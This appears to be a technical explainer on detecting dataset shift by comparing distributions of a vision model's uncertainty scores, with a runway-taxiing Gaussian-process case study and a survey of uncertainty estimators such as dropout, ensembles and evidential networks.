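# Detecting dataset shift from the distribution of a vision model's uncertainty

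## Dataset shift and predictive uncertainty

A neural network that steers a car by camera takes in an image and outputs a steering angle, many times a second. Its developers train it on tens of thousands of images from recorded driving, each paired with the angle a human driver chose at that moment. They adjust the network's parameters until its angles are close to the human ones. If every training image shows a clear day, this procedure does not determine how the network will steer in fog. The network still outputs an angle in the usual format, because it runs the same arithmetic on any grid of pixel values. That angle may be badly wrong, and nothing about it indicates the error.

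Dataset shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of the data it receives in use. One way to detect it is to record an uncertainty score for the model's prediction on each image, then compare the distribution of recent scores with their distribution under training conditions. This method doesn't require anyone to describe a particular shift, such as fog, in advance or to collect images of it.

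The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is already investigating failures of this sort on public roads. In March 2026 it stepped up its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. The cars already had software for detecting degraded camera performance, but in the crashes the agency reviewed, it either failed to detect the poor visibility or produced an alert only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions such as glare, fog or dust had impaired the system. It also asks how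 the software recognises an obscured view, with confidence scores given as one possibility. The case was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of its answers.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for an image and y for the correct answer to it, such as the right steering angle. The training data have a joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

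P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Under dataset shift, the joint distribution P(x, y) = P(x)P(y | x) differs between training and use. P(x) is the probability of each image, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the image. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sets out the taxonomy that much later work follows. It sorts shifts by which of these two factors changes.

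In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the images look different but the labels mean the same thing.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose the developers record their data on motorways, where the correct steering angle is nearly always close to zero, and a customer then drives over a mountain pass. Sharp bends look the same as they did in the training images, but there are far more of them. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) applies these definitions to machines whose models predict a quantity, and calls label shift "target shift".

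Concept shift is a change in P(y | x) while P(x) stays the same. If a garage fits a car with steering gear of a different ratio, the road looks the same as before, but the same bend now requires a different steering-wheel angle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates this as the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure. A monitor that sees only images cannot detect it, because the images have not changed.

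Real shifts often change more than the inputs. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* distinguishes "pure" covariate shift from a "mixed" form in which the distribution of answers changes along with that of the inputs. An evening drive on an unfamiliar road would be a mixed shift, because both the light and the bends are different.

Fog and dusk are covariate shifts while the lane markings remain visible. They change what the camera records but not the car's position in the lane, so the correct steering angle stays the same. Once they hide the markings, the images lose information and the shift may no longer be a pure covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives examples in which a loss of information in the inputs destroys the covariate-shift property. It also discusses an earlier finding that a transformation of the inputs preserves the property only if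 the transformation is invertible.

Thin haze roughly meets that condition, because it lowers contrast and image processing can raise it again. Dense fog does not, because a car half a metre left of the lane centre and a car half a metre right of it could both produce the same blank grey image. The right answer for that image then depends on where cars on that road tend to be. If they drift to either side equally often, the odds are even, but on a road with a steady crosswind they might be nine to one. P(y | x) therefore differs between the two roads for the same image. Dusk has the same effect once it is too dark for the camera to detect the lane markings.

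### Why a monitor cannot watch the error directly

Monitoring a model's error directly means comparing its output with the true value, which developers have during training but nobody supplies from moment to moment on a real road or runway. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained steering networks on more than 32,000 sunny images from a driving simulator, each with the angle that a human expert had chosen. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) used a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft has strayed from the runway centreline, and took the true distance from a flight simulator's internal variables. They point out that this value may be missing in operation. Having a human steer along for comparison would defeat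 the purpose of the network, and a vehicle with another instrument good enough to check every output would have little need of it.

Medicine has a similar difficulty. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that the true labels for deployed clinical models are often delayed, costly or unavailable. They therefore distinguish a statistical test for any change in the data from a test for whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance the user sets. Only the second test needs labels.

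*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) notes that a mild corruption of the images can change their distribution without worsening the model's performance. A shift is harmful if it makes the model's predictions or the vehicle's behaviour worse, and a monitor without labels can only infer that harm. Uncertainty is probably a better basis for the inference than raw pixels because it depends on what the model does with the image, but it does not measure error.

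### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Predictive uncertainty is a number that estimates how unreliable a single prediction is. For example, a steering network might predict an angle of 4 degrees with an uncertainty of 1 degree. The uncertainty can come from the network itself or from a second model that monitors it.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularized in computer vision a distinction between two sources of predictive uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input. For example, a blank wall provides almost no information to a network estimating distance from a single image, however many walls were in the training set. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant training data. Kendall and Gal found that it was higher for people, who were rare in their training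 images.

They also tested networks on unfamiliar data. A depth-estimating network trained on one image collection, Make3D, had an average epistemic variance of 2.78 on new images from that collection and 4.87 on indoor scenes from another. Its aleatoric variance barely changed (0.485 and 0.461). They concluded from results like these that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set, and that a safety-critical system therefore needs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Their other experiment fits that conclusion less well. When a network that labels the parts of road scenes was given indoor scenes, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

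In the same study, a depth network trained on only a quarter of Make3D had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar images, well above the fully trained network's variance on unfamiliar ones. For monitoring, an uncertainty value can therefore be judged high or low only by comparing it with the same model's values under known conditions.

Fog can raise both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should go up because the network was trained without foggy images, and adding some to the training set would bring it down again. Aleatoric uncertainty goes up because the markings are partly invisible, and even training on a million foggy images would not remove that uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), which treats the two kinds jointly in classification, notes that measuring something extra can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For a car in fog, that might mean adding a radar.

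The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split contains contradictions and proposes a replacement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more training data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although epistemic uncertainty is commonly described as the part that more data removes. In its construction, a hidden yes-or-no fact, with both values equally likely, determines the answer, and data gathered in the ordinary way contains no information about that fact. The standard mathematical measure classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of ordinary data reduces it, while a single observation of a different kind would remove it completely.

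Whether more training data reduces a network's uncertainty depends on which data is added. Another hundred thousand images taken at noon in clear weather may not reduce its uncertainty in fog, which is why the definition above includes the word *relevant*. A monitor for dataset shift can mostly ignore this dispute, because it only needs a measure of uncertainty that changes when conditions change, whatever the cause. The choice of measure still matters, since a purely aleatoric one may not change when conditions are new but the images are sharp and clear.

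### From single values to a density

Suppose a steering network has scored 100 images from a clear day and 100 from fog. An environment is a fixed set of conditions under which images are collected, so these images come from two environments. Grouping the scores into bins half a degree wide gives a histogram for each one.

| Uncertainty (degrees) | Clear: images | Clear: density | Fog: images | Fog: density |
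|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 48 | 0.96 | 14 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 22 | 0.44 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 8 | 0.16 | 32 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.32 |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.12 |

The density column divides each bar's share of the images by the bar's width. For clear images between 0.5 and 1.0 degrees, that is 0.48 / 0.5 = 0.96. The bar's area, height times width, therefore equals its share of the images, 0.48. With more images and narrower bars, the outline approaches a smooth curve called the probability density. The area under this curve over any interval is the probability that a value falls in that interval. The total area is always 1, so we can compare the shape of a density from 5,000 images with that of a density from 50. The model's uncertainty distribution for that environment is the spread of values that such a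 curve describes.

### One unusual image or a different distribution

Detecting that one image is unusual is different from detecting that a group of images comes from a different distribution. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training data, and the usual way to detect one is to set a threshold on its score. With the figures in the table, a threshold of 2 degrees would flag 2 percent of the clear images, which seems tolerable, but it would miss 78 percent of the foggy ones, because most foggy images have an uncertainty that a clear image could also have.

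A group of images can reveal fog even when no single image in it looks unusual. The model's uncertainty is above 1.5 degrees for about one in ten clear images and more than half of foggy ones. A group of 20 images should therefore contain, on average, 2 such values on a clear day and about 11 in fog. If the images were independent, the chance of 11 or more on a clear day would be below one in a million. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so a real group of 20 provides weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

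A test on the distribution of uncertainty can miss a single unusual image. An overturned lorry on an otherwise ordinary drive may produce one extreme value, but one value in a sample of 20 barely changes the distribution. A system that has to react to the lorry needs a test on single images.

Dadalto and colleagues formalise both tasks and say that single-sample detection is poorly suited to finding distribution shifts. For the group task, they assume that reference samples exist, that labels do not arrive right after prediction, and that nobody updates the model in the meantime. Comparing full image distributions is infeasible because images have too many dimensions, so they reduce each image to one score and compare the scores.

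They also write the distribution in use as a mixture, (1 − β) p + β v, where p is the training distribution, v is a different distribution, and β is the share of v. Patchy fog has an intermediate β. At β = 0.3, the table gives between 4 and 5 values above 1.5 degrees in a group of 20. Around 4 percent of clear-day groups would contain 5 or more by chance, so detecting a partial shift takes a larger group or a longer wait.

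### The method in four steps

1. Score each image. The model, or a second model beside it, computes one uncertainty value per image.
2. Store a reference set. The developers run the model on held-out images from the training conditions and keep the values. The images have to be held out because a model tends to be too sure of examples it has trained on. The second model that Asaadi and colleagues attach to their network has zero uncertainty on its own training examples.
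3. Compare recent values with the reference. The monitor collects the latest values into a deployment window and checks, for instance with a two-sample test, whether they could plausibly come from the reference distribution.
4. Act on the result. If the difference is too large to put down to chance, the vehicle can slow down, alert a human or hand over control.

Implementations differ most in how they compare new uncertainty scores with the reference distribution. Grewal and colleagues store the scores from sunny laps in the simulator as a reference, fit a smooth curve to them, and set a threshold at which the curve predicts a chosen false alarm rate, the rate at which the monitor signals a shift when there is none. They then cut each drive into short windows and compare the highest score in each window with the threshold, so a single high score is enough to raise the alarm. Asaadi and colleagues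 instead compare whole densities, one for each set of weather and light conditions.

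## The runway experiment: uncertainty in clear, foggy and dusk conditions

Asaadi and colleagues presented their runway experiment in September 2019, at a conference on dependable computing in Naples, and later posted a copy dated 2023. Their main aim was to quantify the accuracy of a neural network, rather than to detect shifts, because aviation regulators want evidence that an aircraft's components are accurate enough before they approve it. The comparison of uncertainty distributions came out of this work as a possible monitor for use during operation.

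An unmanned aircraft taxis along a simulated runway with a camera on its wing pointing towards the nose. A convolutional network uses each frame to estimate the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance of the nose wheel from the runway centreline. Values are negative to the left of the line and positive to the right. Conventional control software steers using this estimate. If the wheel is 1.0 metre to the right and the network outputs 1.3, the network's estimation error is 0.3 metres.

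The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so running it again on the same image produces the same estimate and gives no information about the error. Asaadi and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, a Gaussian process, to examples of the network's errors. For each new image, the Gaussian process outputs a predicted error and a standard deviation around that prediction, which is the uncertainty score in this experiment.

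### Four environments

The simulator had five weather settings and four times of day, and the published results cover four of the 20 combinations. The researchers captured the screen while taxiing the aircraft under several software controllers and by hand with a joystick. They trained the network only on images from Clear Noon. They then ran it on 5,600 images from Clear Noon and Overcast Noon, calculated its errors, and selected 600 of these examples for the Gaussian process.

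Each image consists of 216,000 numbers (360 by 200 pixels in three colours), and Gaussian processes work poorly with inputs that long. The Gaussian process therefore compares images using the values that the network computes just after its convolutional layers. Principal components analysis first shortens this list of values by keeping the few combinations that vary most and discarding the rest. The 600 examples were chosen using clustering, which groups similar images together.

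| Environment | Network trained on it | Gaussian process fitted to it | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Noon | yes | yes | noon set |
| Overcast Noon | no | yes | noon set |
| Foggy Noon | no | no | fog set |
| Clear 6pm | no | no | dusk set |

The noon set leaves out the 600 images that went into the Gaussian process.

### Gaussian process regression

Regression means estimating a continuous quantity from an input. Suppose each image were reduced to a single number x, and we knew the network's error at five values of x. Infinitely many curves pass through those five points. Many regression methods pick one, but a Gaussian process assigns a probability distribution to all the possible curves, as Wang explains in *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020). The prediction at a new x is the average height of the curves there, and the uncertainty is how widely they spread.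 The spread is small near a known point, where the curves have little room to diverge, and grows further away.

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), formally defines a Gaussian process as a set of random quantities, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here each random quantity is the network's error at one input. A Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, with about 68 percent of values within one standard deviation of the mean and 95 percent within two. In a joint distribution, each pair of quantities also has a covariance, which is large and positive when the two tend to be high or low together.

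A formula called the kernel supplies the covariances. Asaadi and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

In this formula, d is the distance between the inputs x and x′. The prior variance s² is the variance of the error before any examples are observed. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the error can change much. The errors on two images with almost identical inputs have a correlation close to 1, so knowing one error nearly determines the other. At a distance of three length scales, the correlation is about 0.01.

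Fitting the process to data means keeping only the curves that agree with the examples, and for Gaussian distributions this has an exact solution. Let X be the inputs of the training examples, E the network's errors on them, and X′ the new inputs. Let K(A, B) be the matrix of kernel values between every member of A and every member of B. If the mean before any data is zero, the errors at X′ have

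mean = K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E

covariance = K(X′, X′) − K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, X′)

The mean is a weighted sum of the known errors. K(X′, X′) is the covariance before any examples, and the subtracted term is how much the examples reduce it. The diagonal entries of the resulting matrix are the variances for single images, and their square roots are the standard deviations.

These are the textbook's formulas. The covariance formula in Asaadi and colleagues' paper has only one of the two factors that link new inputs to training inputs. This is almost certainly a misprint, because with 600 examples and one new image the printed matrices have incompatible shapes.

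Both formulas assume exact observations of the error. Rasmussen and Williams accept this assumption for some computer simulations, and the simulator in this experiment supplied the true position. The standard deviation therefore does not account for noise in the image, and it counts as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### An example with one training point

Take a single training example and a prior standard deviation of 1 metre. The covariance formula then reduces to

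variance = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

because the kernel value between the new input and the example enters twice. For an image half a length scale away, exp(−0.25) is 0.78, so the variance is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.47 metres. The table gives the results at other distances for two different histories. In one, the network was wrong by 0.4 metres on the training example. In the other it was wrong by 4 metres.

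| Distance (length scales) | Predicted error after a 0.4 m error | Predicted error after a 4 m error | Standard deviation in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 m | 4.00 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 | 0.35 m | 3.53 m | 0.47 m |
| 1 | 0.24 m | 2.43 m | 0.80 m |
| 2 | 0.05 m | 0.54 m | 0.99 m |

The last column does not depend on how badly the network did, because the known errors E do not appear in the covariance formula. Once the modeller has fixed the kernel, the standard deviation depends only on where the new input lies relative to the training inputs. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) makes the link to distance exact. The variance measures the gap between the kernel's bell-shaped curve centred on the new input and the closest match that can be made by adding scaled copies of the curve centred on the training inputs.

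However, the kernel itself usually depends on the data. *Functional Gaussian processes for regression with linear PDE models* (2014) points out that modellers can use the observed outputs to choose the kernel's parameters, so those outputs affect the uncertainty indirectly. With the kernel above, this influence changes the scale for all images at once and does not single out the images on which the network failed. For example, if the length scale is halved, a distance of half a length scale becomes a full one and the standard deviation rises from 0.47 to 0.80, even though the images and errors are the same. Asaadi and colleagues left out the details of their fitting for brevity.

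*Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that this standard deviation equals the worst error the interpolation could make over functions of limited size, as measured by the kernel. In the runway experiment, the interpolated function is the network's error, which is the error a pilot would care about. A high standard deviation therefore means that the Gaussian process may estimate the network's error badly, though the network itself may be accurate. At distance zero in the table, the uncertainty is zero even though the network is off by as much as 4 metres.

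Uncertainty falls when more training examples are nearby. With training points one length scale away on both sides of the new input, the standard deviation is 0.59 metres, compared with 0.80 for a single point on one side. The standard deviation can never exceed its prior value, here 1 metre, and it nearly reaches that value at two length scales. A hazy runway at that distance would therefore get almost the same score as a completely black frame at ten length scales.

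### Results at noon, in fog and at dusk

The paper first tests the Gaussian process on the noon set, where it should do well. There, 68 percent of the network's actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91 percent within two. A Gaussian distribution would give 68 and 95 percent, and the paper calls the model reasonably accurate. That seems fair for ordinary images. But 9 percent of the errors fell outside two standard deviations when about 5 percent should have, so the large surprises that a safety monitor is meant to catch were nearly twice as common as the model implied.

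Asaadi and colleagues then plotted the probability density of the standard deviation for each of the three test sets. The fog and dusk curves were noticeably shifted from the noon curve, toward higher uncertainty. The researchers took this as a sign of dataset shift and concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted in the new environments.

They compared the curves by eye. They ran no two-sample test and gave no false alarm rate, so the result does not show how many images a monitor would need to tell fog from noon reliably. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built a shift alarm for a similar taxiing task with a guaranteed false alarm probability of at most 1 percent.

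Still, the shifted curves show that the monitor responded to both fog and the change to 6pm. The Gaussian process had no examples from either condition, so its standard deviation would rise if they moved the network's intermediate values away from the 600 training examples. If the network had computed much the same values in fog as in clear air, the curves would have coincided. The experiment cannot show whether the monitor can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

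The paper gives no error figures for fog or dusk, though the authors could have computed them, and no coverage figures like the 68 and 91 percent for noon. Without the errors, one cannot conclude that the network is unreliable in those conditions.

Experiments with similar networks make the conclusion plausible for fog. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a taxiing network trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, whose estimates became significantly worse in heavy weather. The conclusion is less certain for dusk. When Luo and colleagues let a network trained on mornings steer a simulated aircraft between 5pm and 10pm, the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20pm. Images from 6pm would fall just before that point, but the season, airport and network may all have been different in the 2019 experiment, so the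 times can't be compared directly. The dusk curve could have been an early warning of serious errors, or a false alarm in light that the network could still handle.

A harder test was available. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network for the same task from the same US defence research programme. In more than 4,000 simulated runs, it did well in the late morning and badly in the early morning, as might be expected in dim light. It also did badly between 2pm and 3pm, although the sky was cloudless and the runway bright and clear. The cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

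A person would probably see nothing wrong with those afternoon images. Clear 2pm was one of the settings available to Asaadi and colleagues, and an uncertainty density for it, alongside the network's errors, would have shown whether the Gaussian process detects a harmful shift that is easy to overlook.

### The alarm line on a clear run

Single images were judged against a threshold, drawn as a line on a plot of uncertainty over time. Each image's uncertainty was a standard deviation, and the threshold was the mean of these values in the noon set plus twice their spread. If, for example, the noon values averaged 0.3 metres with a spread of 0.1 metres, the threshold would be 0.5 metres, and any image with a higher uncertainty would count as abnormal.

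How often such a line raises a false alarm depends on the shape of the distribution. If the noon values followed a bell curve, about 2 percent of them would lie above the line. If the distribution were strongly lopsided, the share could be as high as 20 percent, the maximum for any distribution. The paper does not report the false-alarm rate.

The paper plots a run of about 1,200 images from Clear Noon, with a software controller steering. Over roughly the first 350 images, the Gaussian process's uncertainty was abnormally high, and some of the network's actual errors fell outside even the two-standard-deviation band. After that, the Gaussian process predicted the errors accurately. A monitor that flagged such high uncertainty would have signalled dataset shift for more than a quarter of the run, even though the network had trained in the same weather and light. Neighbouring frames look much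 alike, so this is better counted as one long false alarm than as 350 separate ones.

The alarm still had some value, because the Gaussian process was unreliable over that stretch and a warning not to depend on it would have been correct. The warning would have been wrong only if someone took it to describe the weather or the light.

Asaadi and colleagues suggested that the 600 examples included too few from this part of the environment. That is consistent with the small example above, where removing one of two neighbouring training points raises the standard deviation from 0.59 to 0.80 metres. An easy check would be to add examples from that stretch, refit the model and see whether the uncertainty drops, but they did not report doing this.

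Another possibility is that the stretch was difficult. The airport had centrelines of varying quality, some of them partly hidden. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet's performance can depend heavily on position along the runway. It veered off completely where a second runway crossed the first and obscured its markings, and a retrained version still had difficulty there and at the start of the runway. If the 2019 run began at such a spot, both explanations could be true, because a sample of 600 images could easily miss an unusual stretch of runway.

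The remedies differ, though. Giving the Gaussian process more examples would lower its uncertainty over the difficult stretch and stop the alarm, but the network would keep making the same errors there.

The episode also shows a weakness in defining an environment by weather and time of day alone. The camera's view depends on the aircraft's position too, so a reference set with too few images from one end of the runway will make that end look like a new environment. Fixing this requires reference images from every position the aircraft will pass through, in each kind of weather meant to count as normal.

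### Overcast skies and large errors without uncertainty

The network was trained only under clear skies, so Overcast Noon is a dataset shift relative to its training data. But the Gaussian process was given examples from Overcast Noon, and the noon set used to choose the alarm threshold contained more of them. A monitor built this way treats overcast skies as normal, even if they reduce the network's accuracy.

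This need not be a flaw, since the Gaussian process can learn from those examples how wrong the network tends to be under cloud. That knowledge goes into the predicted error, however, and not into the standard deviation. Suppose an operator requires the network's error to stay below 1 metre, and consider two images:

- On an overcast image the Gaussian process predicts an error of 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the network meets the requirement is below one in a million.
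- On a foggy image it predicts an error of zero with a standard deviation of 0.99. The chance is about 69 percent.

A monitor that uses only the standard deviation would flag the foggy image and pass the overcast one, even though the overcast one is far more dangerous. Asaadi and colleagues describe using the full predicted distribution to calculate the probability that the error stays within a given limit. They had no accuracy requirement for their network, so they reported the distribution itself. To detect shift, they used only the standard deviation, leaving out the mean that the Gaussian process also predicts.

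The two outputs also call for different responses. A high standard deviation is a reason to collect labelled images in the new conditions and measure the network's performance. If the predicted error is large and the standard deviation is small, someone has already measured that performance, and either the network needs retraining or the aircraft needs another way to locate the centreline.

### What the authors left open

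The paper described its indicator of dataset shift as simple and said that it deserved more in-depth study. It tested only one kernel and did not compare the Gaussian process with other ways of estimating uncertainty. It also raised a concern about the compressed inputs. If the network computes similar intermediate values for two very different images, the Gaussian process places them close together and its uncertainty stays low. Principal components analysis can make this worse by discarding values that vary little at noon, which may be the ones that a new kind of weather changes most.

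According to Rasmussen and Williams, the computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so using all 5,600 noon images instead of 600 would have taken about 800 times as much work in the main step. In a later model of the whole taxiing system, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, replaced the Gaussian process with a collection of decision trees because of the computation it needed for images, and added a separate detector for unusual inputs.

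## How neural networks estimate their uncertainty

In the runway experiment, the uncertainty score came from a separate Gaussian process. Other methods get a score from the network itself, or from several copies of it. The scores measure different things, so a foggy image can sharply raise one and leave another unchanged.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need, which depends mostly on the number of forward passes (runs of a network on one image). A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds, the hardware can run three passes one after another in that time, but it would have to run some in parallel to fit five.

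### Softmax entropy

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The entropy of the probabilities measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

If a network choosing between steering left, straight and right assigns them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.10 when all three are equally likely. Calculating the entropy takes very little computation beyond one forward pass.

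Entropy rises when an image looks like a borderline case between classes, which is different from being unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, Yoon and Kim (2024) trained a classifier on points that form two interlocking crescents. Its uncertainty was high along the boundary between the crescents and low almost everywhere else, including far from the training data.

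Networks that predict a steering angle or a cross-track error usually perform regression. They have no class probabilities, so they need a different score.

### A learned variance

A regression network can output two numbers for each image, a prediction μ and a variance σ². For a true value y, training then minimises

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

Kendall and Gal point out that the network learns its uncertainty from its own errors, so nobody has to supply correct values for it. Suppose a prediction is wrong by 0.5 metres. With σ = 0.1, the loss is 10.2 because the estimated uncertainty is far too low. With σ = 2, the loss is 0.72 because the first term penalises unnecessarily high uncertainty. The loss is lowest, at −0.19, when σ = 0.5, the size of the error. Over many images, σ therefore approaches the typical error on images of that kind.

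The predicted variance also requires only one forward pass. It rises when an image has features associated with large errors in training, such as glare or worn markings. In conditions absent from the training data, both the variance and the prediction are extrapolations.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues this when the network is in use. The network processes the same frame T times, each time with different units switched off, and the score is the variance of the T predictions:

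variance = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ((1/T) Σ ŷ_t)²

Kendall and Gal treat this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which many settings of the network's weights remain plausible after training. The variance should rise on images where plausible settings produce different predictions. Each frame requires T passes, so 50 passes of 10 milliseconds each would take half a second if run in sequence.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the dropout variance rises where training data are missing. They fitted small networks to a curve using 15, 50 or 150 training points, with none in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network became less certain in the gap, but the dropout variance stayed nearly constant across the range. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout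 network made large errors inside a hole in the data, but its variance there was the same as elsewhere.

A monitor using that score would have missed the change. But these were toy problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method outright. When they pooled dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, the variance did increase in the gap. Much of the useful signal therefore seems to come from the different starting weights, which are also the basis of the next method.

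### Deep ensembles and the variance split

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five by default. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different order. The networks learn to give roughly the same answers on familiar images, but training doesn't make them agree on unfamiliar ones, so their predictions there tend to spread out. Training each network on a different random resample of the data made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples.

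Five members need five passes per frame, as well as five times the training and storage. Each one outputs a prediction μ_m and a learned variance σ_m². If μ* is the average prediction, the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)²

The first term is the average of the members' variances, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between members, which they usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout allows the same split, with T random selections of units in place of M networks.

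Suppose five members estimate the cross-track error of a taxiing aircraft from one clear image:

| Member | Prediction (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Variance (m²) | Squared distance from average (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | 1.0 | | 0.06 | 0.04 |

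The total variance is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10, so the ensemble places the aircraft 1.0 metre to the right of the centreline with a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. Disagreement alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.20 metres. In a test on a simple curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues likewise found that disagreement between ordinary networks was a worse measure of uncertainty than a measure that included learned variances.

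### Distance-aware networks

A network may compute similar intermediate values for very different images, a weakness that Asaadi and colleagues noted in their own method. Distance-aware networks address this weakness. A well-known example is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), from 2020.

Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Yoon and Kim, who use the technique, explain that it keeps the network from being too sensitive to meaningless changes in an image. In some networks, a layer adds its result to its own input. If the added part stretches distances by a factor of c below 1, two inputs at distance d come out at least (1 − c)d apart, so the layer can bring a clear image and a foggy one closer together but cannot give them the same output.

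SNGP replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Let φ(x) be a list of features computed from the last hidden layer. For regression with a noise variance of 1,

variance = φ(x)ᵀ (I + Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ φ(x)

where the sum runs over the training images. The score rises when an image has a combination of features that few training images had. The size of the matrix depends on the number of features, so the method can use the whole training set, where Asaadi and colleagues had to select 600 examples. Each frame takes one pass and a matrix multiplication.

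### Evidential networks

An evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each of C classes. Yoon and Kim give the standard formulas:

α_c = 1 + e_c

probability of class c = α_c / Σ α

uncertainty u = C / Σ α

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If the network outputs no evidence for left, straight or right, each has a probability of one third and u is 1. If it outputs 9 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still one third, but u falls to 0.1. Softmax entropy would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish no evidence from strong but conflicting evidence.

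A regression version, deep evidential regression, outputs a prediction and three other numbers, ν, α and β. The noise variance is β/(α − 1). Dividing this by ν, which acts as a count of imaginary observations, gives the epistemic variance. Both versions need only one forward pass. Their uncertainty should rise when the network finds little evidence, but their behaviour on unfamiliar images depends on what the network learned to treat as evidence during training.

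### Fog, dusk and the shape of the density

Dense fog removes information from the image, whereas early dusk changes its appearance but leaves the markings visible. In principle the estimators should respond as follows:

| Estimator | Passes per frame | Dense fog | Dusk with visible markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 1 | Rises if several answers seem equally likely | May not change |
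| Learned variance | 1 | Rises if some training images had hidden markings | May not change |
| Monte Carlo dropout | T | Rises if the random selections of units disagree | Should rise, but may stay flat |
| Ensemble disagreement | 5 by default | May rise, or fall if all members output an average answer | Should rise |
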